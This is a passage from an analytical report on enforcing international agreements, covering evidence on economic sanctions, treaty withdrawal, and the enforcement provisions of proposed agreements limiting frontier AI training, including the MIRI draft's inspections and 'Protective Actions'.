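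In October 2024, 11 countries set up a replacement outside the United Nations, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and five European countries. Its first report, published in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, which Russia might have tried to keep out of a UN report. Russia cannot veto the new team, but the team has no UN mandate, and its other members are all allies or close partners of the United States. Governments that distrust the United States can dismiss the team's findings more easily than those of a panel with Russian and Chinese members.

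### Automatic penalties or political discretion

Automatic penalties make it harder for allies to shield a violator. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions on Iran in 2025, but to block snapback they needed a majority, which they did not have. In the deterrence condition, automatic penalties therefore raise p, the chance of detection and punishment. They also let smaller states avoid making a public choice. A country that buys its oil from the violator may be unwilling to vote for a penalty but willing to let one take effect.

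However, an automatic rule enforces a mistaken finding as reliably as a correct one, and snapback does not even require a finding. At the WTO, the members could have corrected the judges, because only members can adopt official interpretations of the agreements. *Arrested norm development* notes that they never used this power, even when the judges' own interpretations were highly controversial. After objecting for years, the United States instead blocked the appointment of judges. A political body that can refuse to adopt a bad ruling may protect the system from this kind of obstruction, though the old trade rules gave that power to the losing country.

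Discretion also lets governments avoid a dangerous confrontation. North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty about two weeks after the IAEA's Board backed a special inspection, and Iran suspended its new inspection arrangement after snapback. A council that can choose when to act may keep a state in the treaty and inspectors at work there. But delay also helps the violator, and a council whose members trade with the violator will usually find a reason to wait.

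Great powers may also refuse to join a system that could punish them automatically. In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union would not have accepted the UN Charter without a veto. The WTO is a partial counterexample, because the United States accepted reverse consensus there. But it later disabled the system without leaving it, so a great power's signature is a poor guarantee that it will accept rulings against it.

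Different steps can have different decision rules. An unnecessary inspection or short suspension does limited harm, and governments can quickly reverse a suspension, so these steps could take effect automatically unless a large majority objects. Long economic sanctions are harder to undo and more likely to provoke a crisis, which is a good reason to require a vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention already combines the two approaches, making inspections hard to stop but requiring a two-thirds vote for penalties. Its three-quarters rule for stopping an inspection could also work for minor penalties. Governments could then correct an obvious error, which they can hardly ever do under reverse consensus because the winning country can insist on the ruling. The supporting bodies also need defaults that keep them running, such as letting experts stay in their posts until governments choose successors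 and continuing last year's budget until governments agree on a new one.

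## Do sanctions and suspensions change behaviour, and what if the state leaves?

Treaty suspensions are too rare for statistics to show how often they change a violator's behaviour. Most of the evidence therefore concerns economic sanctions, which governments have imposed or threatened more than a thousand times since 1945. A common estimate is that sanctions achieve their political aims in about a third of cases, but published figures range from 4 to 56 percent, depending on what counts as a sanction and as a success.

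### How often do sanctions succeed?

The estimate of one third comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, economists who collected cases in which governments had cut off trade or finance for political ends. Their 1990 edition covered 115 cases since 1914 and classed 40 as successes. A case was a success if the sanctioning governments got at least part of the result they wanted and the sanctions contributed substantially to it. The team explained in an essay for Cato Unbound that pleasing voters at home did not count.

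*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) extended the collection to 174 case studies, and the success rate stayed at about a third. Elliott warns against generalising from these cases in *Economic Sanctions and US Power*. The cases differ greatly, and the team's 12 economic and political variables leave most of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

Robert Pape, an American political scientist, reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five, or about 4 percent of the 115 cases. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997) attributes 18 of the other 35 to the direct or indirect use of force. In eight, Pape found no evidence that the target had made the concession. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were impossible to judge. Elliott disputed the recoding, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

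Pape sets a strict test by asking what sanctions achieve on their own. If a government gave in to an embargo and a military threat together, he credits the threat. His figure is therefore too pessimistic for a great power that can combine the two, but it is appropriate for a treaty body, which has no army. He also excludes disputes over trade itself, where he agrees that economic pressure can work.

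The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset includes trade disputes, as well as threats that were never carried out. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, describe 1,412 cases, of which 845 led to sanctions and 567 involved only threats. They give two success rates for each definition of success, because the outcome of 388 cases is unknown or still open. They count those cases as failures in the lower rate and exclude them from the higher one.

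| Count | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues, 1990 edition | 115, 1914–1990 | The target changed its policy at least partly, and sanctions contributed substantially | About 34% |
| Pape | The same 115 | The target conceded, and force did not decide the matter | About 4% |
| TIES, strict | 1,412, 1945–2005 | The target gave in fully or partly | 27–38% |
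| TIES, broad | The same 1,412 | The target gave in or the two sides reached a settlement | 41–56% |

The high TIES figures are weak evidence about weapons programmes, because nearly half of the cases were purely about trade and a settlement may include concessions by both sides. The comparison between sanctions imposed by several countries and by one is more useful. By the strict definition, sanctions by several countries succeeded in 51 percent of the cases with known outcomes, and sanctions by one country in 31 percent. Part of that gap may be because coalitions form more easily against weak or unpopular targets.

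*Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reviews a newer collection of 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Of the 455 that aimed to defend human rights, about 40 percent ended in full or partial success, 15 percent failed, 5 percent ended in a settlement, and the rest were still in force. Sanctions meant to bring down a government often failed. But these outcomes come from public documents and the sanctioning governments' own announcements, and a government that wants to drop a failed embargo has a reason to claim it succeeded.

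Djankov and Su (2024), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions*, examined about 30 years of data and found that sanctions on countries work only when the goal is easy to measure. Sabatini and Isard (2025) similarly recommend fewer and clearer objectives, with an agreed way of measuring both success and unintended harm. This favours treaty bodies, because they can ask a state to declare certain factories by a certain date, which is far easier to measure than better behaviour. Such requests can still fail, as when Syria refused one.

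### The threats that nobody has to carry out

Selection bias affects all these success rates. Governments that fear sanctions most tend to give way before anyone imposes them, so sanctions mostly take effect against governments that have already decided to endure them.

Suppose 100 governments want to start a forbidden programme. The prospect of sanctions deters 80 of them. The other 20 go ahead, and sanctions then stop two. A researcher who studies only the sanctions that were imposed finds a success rate of 10 percent, although the policy has prevented or stopped 82 of the 100 programmes.

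The TIES data partly confirm this. Of the 576 successes by the broad definition, 262 came at the threat stage, before any sanctions began. If unknown outcomes count as failures, imposed sanctions succeeded in 314 of 845 cases, or 37 percent, and including threats raises the rate only to 41 percent. (Felbermayr and colleagues cite a rate of over half, from an earlier and smaller version of the dataset.) If selection hides a large number of successes, most of them must be cases where no explicit threat was needed. Governments know that sanctions will probably follow a nuclear test, and no dataset records the governments that never started a weapons programme for this reason.

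Nicholas Miller, an American political scientist, looked for these missing cases in nuclear history. From the late 1970s, American law made sanctions much more likely for countries that sought nuclear weapons. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, compared countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, compiled a record of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail. He found that sanctions had failed to halt programmes already under way but had deterred states from starting new ones. The effect depended on how much a state relied on the United States for trade and security. The states that went ahead and incurred sanctions had little to lose, which is why the visible record of sanctions looks poor.

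Nicholas Miller of Brown University found that nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the United States had not had to sanction a partner government for pursuing nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998.

Over the same decades, more states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suppliers tightened their export rules, and the Cold War ended. Countries that depended on the United States often had its military protection, so they had less need for a bomb. Miller's comparison between dependent and independent states helps, but it cannot fully separate the effect of fearing the loss of American support from the effect of being satisfied with it. Reviewers in an ISSF roundtable on his later book still found his case for sanctions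 convincing.

The selection argument can also be used to defend a useless penalty, since anyone can claim that the penalty deters violations nobody sees. Miller's version is credible because its prediction, that the decline would be concentrated among states with much to lose, could have failed. The same prediction suggests that penalties would deter less in a treaty among great powers, which depend on others far less than Taiwan or South Korea depended on the United States.

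In his thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller also found that a credible threat of sanctions could stop a programme already under way if the state depended on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. This suggests that a clear warning is worth giving early, because a government that already expected sanctions and went ahead anyway learns nothing new from it.

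### What each penalty takes away

The dependence that Miller measured differs from one kind of penalty to another.

| What the state loses | Examples | When the loss matters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status and votes | Syria's vote in the OPCW | The government wants other members' respect | A determined violator can easily bear it |
| Benefits of the treaty | Technical assistance, emissions trading | The benefit is worth more than the violation | It has no hold on a state that leaves or has no use for the benefit |
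| Materials and technology | Reactor fuel, controlled chemicals, advanced chips | Few suppliers exist and the state cannot replace them | The state may build its own supply |
| Wider trade and finance | Sanctions on Iran's oil and banks | The economy depends on the countries imposing the penalty | It hurts civilians and the sanctioning countries, and outsiders may go on trading |

Suspending a right puts pressure on a government only to the extent that the government values that right. Technical assistance matters to a country that needs foreign engineers but hardly at all to one that exports reactors. The rights that a treaty can suspend most easily, such as votes, are usually those that a serious violator values least. Governments can make suspension more effective by giving members a benefit they want to keep, such as the fund they added to the ozone treaty in 1990.

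Controls on materials and technology can also slow the forbidden work even if the government never changes its mind, so counting only concessions understates their effect. But they encourage the target to make the controlled goods itself. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, gives the example of Chinese investment in semiconductor manufacturing after American export controls.

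A country under wider sanctions looks for other customers. China and India bought about three quarters of Russia's crude oil exports in early 2023, up from 26 percent in 2021, according to figures quoted by Felbermayr and colleagues. Countries that stay outside a coalition can profit from the target's discounts, so if only half of a treaty's members apply a penalty, it may mostly redirect trade.

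Iacoviello's review finds that raising sanctions gradually can weaken them, which is awkward for staged enforcement. Western governments tightened their measures on Russia bit by bit between 2014 and 2022, and Russia used the time to find new suppliers and prepare its economy. The League of Nations made a similar mistake after Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, imposing limited sanctions that left out oil, and Italy responded by becoming more self-sufficient.

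Neither case closely resembles a treaty procedure that lasts a few months, but there is a real danger that limited early sanctions will help the target prepare to withstand the full penalty. It would be better for the early stages of enforcement to consist of questions, inspections and deadlines, with the economic measures prepared in advance and imposed together if the target misses the deadline. Within that package, financial measures should perhaps come first. Iacoviello cites work by Bayer, Gilch and Saidi which found that financial sanctions followed by trade sanctions were more effective than trade sanctions alone.

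The countries that impose sanctions also have to keep them up. Their losses are usually small relative to the whole economy, but *Do Sanctions Backfire?* (2026), a paper on the costs of supporting Ukraine, points out that some groups can lose heavily even when the economy is resilient, particularly where it relied on Russian energy. Those groups have the strongest reason to lobby for an end to the sanctions, so a coalition may last longer if its members compensate the industries and regions that lose most.

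Some suspensions would mainly hurt the enforcers. A treaty body should not respond to a violation by suspending the violator's duty to report or to admit inspectors, because a cheating government would welcome that penalty. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights but left all its duties in place. Governments acting alone sometimes cut off reporting, especially when it is mutual. In 2023, after Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, the United States stopped sending Russia much of the information that the treaty required. This was a fair reply to Russia's conduct, but it left both sides knowing less about each other's missiles. A safer penalty withdraws the violator's access to other members' confidential data, or its right to demand inspections of them, while inspectors continue to receive information.

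### Harm to civilians and the case for targeting

Broad sanctions harm people who had no say in the violation. Iacoviello links the UN embargo on Iraq in the 1990s to malnutrition, shortages of medical supplies and higher mortality. The number of deaths is still disputed. The demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Iraq's government had manipulated the survey behind the most widely quoted estimates of child deaths, and that later surveys showed no comparable rise. The shortages were real, but they did not bring down Saddam Hussein's government.

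The wider medical evidence is similar. *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health*, a systematic review, found strong negative effects on health, some of them irreversible. *Effect of economic sanctions on the quality of hospital management*, a study of hospitals in Niger, found that sanctions coincided with shortages of therapeutic supplies and more deaths among severely malnourished children. The sanctions followed a military coup, which may have disrupted hospitals by itself.

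*Impact of economic sanctions on child health in Cuba* (Escobedo, de Armas and colleagues, 2026) connects American sanctions with the recent rise in Cuban child mortality. But the embargo dates from 1962, and for decades Cuba had lower child mortality than its neighbours. Sanctions can therefore explain the rise only if they became harsher or Cuba became less able to cope with them. Studies of this kind seldom separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of the crisis that led to them, but they agree closely enough that a council considering a broad embargo should expect civilian deaths.

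Targeted sanctions, such as travel bans and frozen bank accounts, are meant to reach the people responsible, but it is unclear how often they change policy. *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the success rate at about 20 percent for most targeted measures and 40 percent for conventional trade and financial sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues, citing older research, say that targeted sanctions usually do better than broad ones. The disagreement is partly over definitions. CNAS counts bans on luxury goods as targeted sanctions, and few governments would give up a weapons programme to end such a ban.

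Targeted sanctions can also harm companies they do not target. After the United States restricted certain Russian companies' access to foreign capital in 2014, those companies borrowed more at home. That made credit scarce for other Russian firms, which shrank more than the sanctioned ones, according to research by Keerati that Iacoviello summarises.

The best case for targeted sanctions on a dangerous technology is that they can hinder the programme even if the government doesn't change its mind. Sanctions on its laboratories, suppliers and shippers make the work slower and more expensive without restricting food or medicine. A broad embargo adds pressure but also causes a great deal of suffering. Pape argues that nationalism makes many populations willing to endure that suffering, and that unpopular rulers can often shift the burden onto their opponents.

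### Why a violator needs a believable way back

A penalty puts pressure on a state only if compliance would end it. Let S be the cost of the penalty, as in the deterrence condition, and G the value to the government of what it would have to give up. Let q be the chance that the penalty ends if the state complies, and r the chance that it ends even if the state does not, for example because the coalition falls apart. Compliance pays if

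(q − r) × S > G

Suppose, for illustration, that S = 60 and G = 40. A state that expects relief with probability 0.9 if it complies and 0.1 if it doesn't should comply, because (0.9 − 0.1) × 60 = 48, which is more than 40. If it comes to doubt the promise of relief and q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the result drops to 30 and it should hold out. If relief is equally likely either way, no penalty is large enough to make the state comply, because complying doesn't improve its chance of relief.

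Miller thinks the United States has badly damaged q. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), he lists four cases. Iraq dismantled its banned weapons programmes after the 1991 war, but the sanctions stayed and the United States invaded in 2003. North Korea froze its plutonium plants and waited for benefits that arrived late. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow its leader. Iran was complying with the 2015 deal when the United States withdrew and reimposed sanctions.

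The four examples are not equally strong. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years, so other governments could not be sure that the weapons were gone, and the Libyan intervention had nothing to do with nuclear technology. Another government weighing an American offer may not care about these distinctions, but it can see that giving up a programme did not protect the people who agreed to it.

Using one penalty for several aims makes the problem worse. Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that American sanctions on Iran were meant to end its nuclear programme, fight terrorism, and punish human rights abuses and interference in the region. An Iranian government that settled only the nuclear dispute could not expect all the sanctions to be lifted. Iacoviello sees a similar difficulty in controls on China's access to chip-making technology, which few people expect to be lifted, whatever China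 does. Such controls may still slow China down, but they give it no reason to comply.

A treaty body can offer better terms than a single government because an election in one country does not change the body's rules. The request to the violator should list what would end the penalty, and the experts who check the work should not be the governments that imposed it. Restoration also needs a deadline, because a council that meets twice a year, or one with a hostile minority, could keep a compliant state waiting indefinitely. Greece got its emissions-trading rights back 17 days after asking. The penalty could lapse a fixed time after the experts certify compliance, unless a large majority votes to continue it. A state might then comply just long enough to recover its rights, so inspections would have to continue afterwards and a second suspension would have to be quicker than the first.

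### If the state leaves

A state that dislikes a penalty, or expects one, can usually withdraw from the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. Under both, the state must notify the other parties and the Security Council, and explain which extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Neither treaty gives anyone the power to reject the explanation.

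These notice periods are short compared with the enforcement procedures they could interrupt. The Chemical Weapons Convention's steps against Syria took more than a year. A government that received a 90-day request could give notice the same day and be out of the Convention when the deadline expired. North Korea used its notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargaining tool in 1993 and left ten years later, and Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before anyone could rule on its emissions. A notice period longer than the enforcement procedure would close this gap, as would a rule that no state can leave while a case against it is open. States that insist on an emergency exit may refuse to sign a treaty with either provision.

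A state that leaves a treaty is still responsible for violations it committed before leaving, and other states can still demand that it make amends. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal frees a state from future obligations but does not affect the rights, obligations and legal situations that the treaty had already created, unless the treaty or the parties provide otherwise.

The rule preserves the claim but not the means of proving it. The standard nuclear safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors lose their right of access just when other governments most want them to have it. Suspending treaty rights is useless against a state that has just given them all up. The main remaining options are the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action, and whatever individual governments are willing to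 do.

In Resolution 1887, adopted in 2009, the Security Council tried to reduce the rewards of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, and affirmed that a departing state remains responsible for its earlier violations. It encouraged countries that export nuclear goods to reserve the right to demand them back, along with any nuclear material produced with them, if the buyer leaves or breaks its safeguards agreement. It also urged exporters to insist that safeguards on those goods continue after an exit. American law already requires a right of return in most nuclear cooperation agreements.

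This is fair, because a state that obtained a reactor by promising peaceful use should not be able to keep it after cancelling the promise. But in practice nobody can ship home a reactor that has run for ten years, and a government that has left to build a bomb will not hand over its fuel. The right is more useful as leverage, because it gives the supplier a clear legal ground for stopping fuel, spare parts and repairs, which hurts a country that still depends on them. It does not affect equipment the state built itself or what its engineers learned.

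Restrictions on trade with non-members do not need the departing state's cooperation. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its members from trading certain chemicals with non-members, including some with ordinary industrial uses, so a country that left would lose legal suppliers and customers in nearly every other country. The restrictions also apply without a new vote, because leaving makes the state a non-member. They work best when almost every producer belongs to the treaty, since a departing state could still buy from a large supplier that stayed outside.

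## What enforcement steps do proposed agreements on frontier AI training contain?

Trade restrictions on non-members might work unusually well for AI, because so few companies can make the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors in them. Only ASML makes the lithography machines that this production requires. The paper's draft agreement depends on these bottlenecks. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it can be built safely.

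The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, has fifteen articles. They offer it as an illustration for negotiators to revise, and they concede that governments lack the political will to adopt it. It covers every stage of enforcement, from the first complaint to the use of force.

### The limits and the checks on them

The parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Models that existed when the agreement began could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller runs would not.

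These limits are strict. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times that amount. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Better methods also cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year, so the draft restricts research into more efficient training and chips as well. Other researchers disagree widely about where to set the limit. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposals that would start regulating at anything from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

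To make checking possible, the parties would move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. States would have 120 days to register these clusters and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Before a training run that needs approval, the developer would give a new secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body, supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

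Some of these rules are interim measures that would stop dangerous activity before anyone had proved a violation. The Technical Body could pause an approved run if the model began to show worrying abilities. Owners would have to switch off chips whose use the Technical Body could not verify, and factories would have to stop making AI chips that it could not track. In an emergency, its Director-General could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it.

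### From a complaint to a penalty

A government that suspected another of a violation would notify that government, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The accused government would have to acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that did not settle the matter, the accusing government could ask the Council to decide it and could request a challenge inspection.

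The Council would initially have two members, the United States and China, and could take active decisions only if both agreed. Once they called for a challenge inspection, the accused state would have 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changed the number.

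If the Council found a violation, it could require extra monitoring or restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military force. Giving up hardware is a far heavier penalty than any the OPCW imposed on Syria. It also works on an unrepentant government, because it takes away the means to commit another violation.

The draft lacks several steps found in older treaties. It sets no deadline for the Council's decision, so a procedure that starts within hours could be deadlocked for months. It also doesn't require the Council to give a violator a final date for remedying the violation, or specify when a state would get its hardware back. Scher and colleagues leave many details to later annexes, which could fill these gaps. The Council's missing deadline is the most serious gap, because they chose short reply times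 in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before acting alone.

### What the draft took from the Chemical Weapons Convention

Scher and colleagues modelled their dispute procedure and challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but changed more than the reply times.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a concern | Within 10 days | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, clarification in 5 days |
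| Decision on a challenge inspection | It goes ahead unless 31 of 41 Council members stop it; accuser and accused cannot vote | The United States and China must both agree |
| Access to the site | Within 108 hours of the team's arrival at the border | Within 24 hours of the Council's call |
| Searches of those leaving | Lorries, but not people or private cars | People and vehicles |
| Inspectors | Staff of the international secretariat | A team that both accuser and accused approve, from lists prepared in advance |
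| Penalties | The Conference may suspend treaty rights after a missed deadline | The Council may demand hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force |
| Referral to the United Nations | Compulsory in particularly grave cases | One option among several |
| Notice of withdrawal | 90 days | 12 months |

The shorter times make sense because data and software are easier to move than a chemical plant. It also makes sense to let officials search people when a trained model fits on a pocket-sized storage device.

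The draft's voting rule is a step backwards because it lets the United States or China block an inspection alone, even if the country refusing is the one under suspicion. Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections "a critical function" but do not explain this change in their commentary on them.

One proposal adds protection for whistleblowers, which, according to the proposal, nuclear safeguards lack. Parties would have to offer asylum to people who reported hidden chips or secret training runs, and to their families. This could matter a great deal, because a secret project needs engineers, and some of them may be afraid of what they are building.

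### Can the United States or China shield itself?

If the United States suspected a secret training run in China, China would have to agree to the inspection, to the finding that it broke the rules, and to its own penalty. The same would apply if China suspected the United States. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". That description could fit a dispute between two smaller countries, but it hardly fits one in which the accused country makes up half of the Council.

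Each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, so the United States could presumably veto an order to pause an American training run.

Scher and colleagues reply that no AI agreement is viable without both countries, and that the Council's composition reflects this. They also expect neither country to depend on the Council for information. Each would run its own verification effort, using its intelligence services, and the Technical Body would have to share everything it learned with both. A veto could therefore prevent a formal finding without keeping information from the other country.

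This explains reasonably well how the two powers would watch each other, but less well how the agreement would restrain them. If one power broke the agreement, the other could withhold approval for its medium-sized training runs without a Council decision, or threaten to leave. The United States and the Soviet Union enforced their Cold War treaties in much the same way, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted that its radar at Krasnoyarsk was illegal, though it took years to do so.

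Countries without a vote on the Council would be worse off. They would still have to obey it, and in a dispute between its members they might have only two rival intelligence reports to judge by. An independent body that published its findings would give them better evidence.

Adding members to the Council, as the draft allows, would not help while decisions need consensus, because each new member could veto them. It would work better to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention more closely and bar both the accuser and the accused from voting. On a Council of only the United States and China, neither could then stop an inspection requested by the other. The limit of 20 inspections a year would prevent either side from using them as harassment. Both governments might refuse to open military data centres on these terms, although the draft already allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites.

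### Protective Actions

Article XII of the draft allows any party to act against a state or group if it has "credible evidence" of activities aimed at building superintelligence in violation of the rules. The action could be cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, or a military attack on data centres. It would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party would first try measures such as economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

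The acting state would also publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the action to seize territory or change a government. It would have to stop once the coalition certified that the forbidden activity had ended or the violator had verifiably given up the relevant chips. The other parties would promise not to treat a properly limited action as aggression and not to retaliate.

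The draft broadens this power elsewhere by defining any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An accuser would therefore not have to prove what a developer intended. This avoids arguments about motives, but it would also put a company that slightly exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mistake in the same legal category as a secret weapons project. The proportionality requirement would be the main protection against an absurd response.

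The decision rules are also backwards, because a party needs the agreement of both the United States and China to inspect a suspected data centre but can sabotage it without anyone's permission. The Council reviews a Protective Action only afterwards, and the United States and China could each block an unfavourable verdict on their own actions.

One objection to permitting the use of force is that it could start the war that the agreement is supposed to prevent. Scher and colleagues answer that states already act against threats to their security, whatever a treaty allows. They argue that written rules strengthen deterrence and make it possible to limit the targets and duration of an attack. MIRI adds that the draft tries to prevent military conflict by giving governments alternatives, including verification, dispute resolution and an orderly way to withdraw.

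These replies are partly convincing. A government that believed a rival was about to build something capable of killing everyone would probably not wait for a treaty to authorise an attack, and a rule that it must try sanctions first might slow it down. But advance permission makes an attack based on weak evidence easier to justify to allies and voters. The promise not to retaliate is least believable between nuclear powers, where retaliation would be most dangerous.

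The legal basis is doubtful too. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not an armed attack. A country that never signed the agreement would not have consented to any of this, and under Article 103 the Charter prevails over other treaties.

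Scher and colleagues cite the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but note that precedents show only that a measure is feasible. Inspectors lost most of their access because of those strikes, and an attack on a data centre could have the same effect. Someone could copy a partly trained model to another site beforehand, and the attacked government would then have a strong reason to keep inspectors out.

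The draft could make force less likely by requiring the accuser, except in a real emergency, to request an inspection first and act only if the other state refused or obstructed it. This would give the accused state a way to prevent an attack, and a refusal would be evidence that other governments could see for themselves.

### How other proposals would enforce their limits

Researchers have given more attention to verifying AI agreements than to enforcing them. Scholefield and colleagues discuss five processes that an agreement would need, including auditing, verification and incentives, but not enforcement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how such an agreement might end but excludes the question of how to handle a disputed withdrawal.

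| Proposal | Computation threshold | Who judges compliance | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence agreement | Approval above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | The United States and China | Loss of hardware, sanctions, possibly force |
| Conditional treaty | For AI safety institutes to set | AI safety institutes | A pause in the model's development |
| Certified jurisdictions | 10²⁴ FLOP | An international AI organisation | Loss of trade in AI products |
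| Secure Chips Agreement | 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | An international AI agency | No imports of advanced chips |
| Threatened sabotage | None | Each rival state | Cyberattacks, then military strikes |

Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend the conditional treaty. AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced models) would examine any model above the threshold at intervals during its development. The institutes would have to be convinced that the model posed no unacceptable risk. If they decided that it did, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that development paused. The rule would cover both military and civilian models, with no exception for an international laboratory.

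This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to stop if it cannot reassure the institutes. But the tests are immature. The UK's institute has said that they cannot certify a system as safe, and small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's results considerably. The treaty also relies on each government to restrain its own companies. Institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so other governments would have to trust the results. A pause would work well against a careless company, but a government that wanted the model finished could pressure its own institute.

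*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes certifying whole countries instead of individual projects. An international organisation would check whether each country's regulations and enforcement met agreed standards. Countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries to keep their certificates. Firms would also need a licence for large training runs, and companies that rent out computing power could refuse to serve an unlicensed firm.

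Like the trade suspensions under the wildlife convention, this penalty needs no cooperation from the violator. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research by Hoffman and others finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. The threat would be strongest against a country whose companies sell AI services abroad. It would do little about a secret military model, which earns no export income, and the proposal covers only civilian AI. Excluding a country as large as the United States or China would also be expensive for everyone else, so governments might hesitate to withdraw its certificate.

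Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explores a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept IAEA safeguards. An international AI agency would set safety standards and monitor compliance, and countries that did not comply could not import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. Exporters could reconsider the restriction if a country later complied.

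Many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment on the international control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The chips also go out of date within a few years, so a buyer cannot stockpile enough to ignore a later ban. Belfield acknowledges that the restrictions would encourage smuggling, more efficient training methods and domestic chip industries. Countries without access to the chips might also resent the division into haves and have-nots, as many do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

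Belfield thinks the most likely version of the proposal would include American allies and exclude China. That version would mostly add conditions to existing export controls, which bar China from buying the best chips whatever it does. Belfield argues that offering to relax the controls in return for verified assurances would at least give China a way to gain more access. The proposal provides no comparable leverage over the United States, which designs most of the chips.

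In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on deterrence instead of a treaty procedure. They expect rival states to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one country dominance through AI. The response could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, continue with open attacks on power supplies or cooling systems, and end with the bombing of data centres. They suggest building data centres far from cities and making the order of escalation clear in advance, so that a crisis is less likely to get out of control.

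Protective Actions depend on much the same threat, but under the draft agreement a state normally has to try other measures first and explain itself publicly. With deterrence alone, each government judges for itself what its rival is doing and how dangerous that is. A false alarm could lead directly to an attack, and the victim of a covert attack has no clear idea what it must do to make the attacks stop.

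Finke is the least optimistic about the great powers, and assumes that material penalties would hardly bind them and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters more if countries expect to keep gaining from trade with one another, and nobody knows whether they would once one of them had advanced AI. A government with no acceptable way out may also be more likely to cheat, so Finke recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

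Scher and colleagues worry more about countries that withdraw. They would require a withdrawing country to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, to remove its large chip clusters and chip-making machinery or make them permanently unusable. This would close the gap that North Korea and Canada used, but it is hard to imagine a great power accepting this rule, because a government that wants to leave so it can train a larger model will not dismantle its data centres first. Scher and colleagues know of little precedent for such a requirement and concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice.

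### Which rights could an agreement suspend?

The proposals contain five benefits that an agreement could withdraw.

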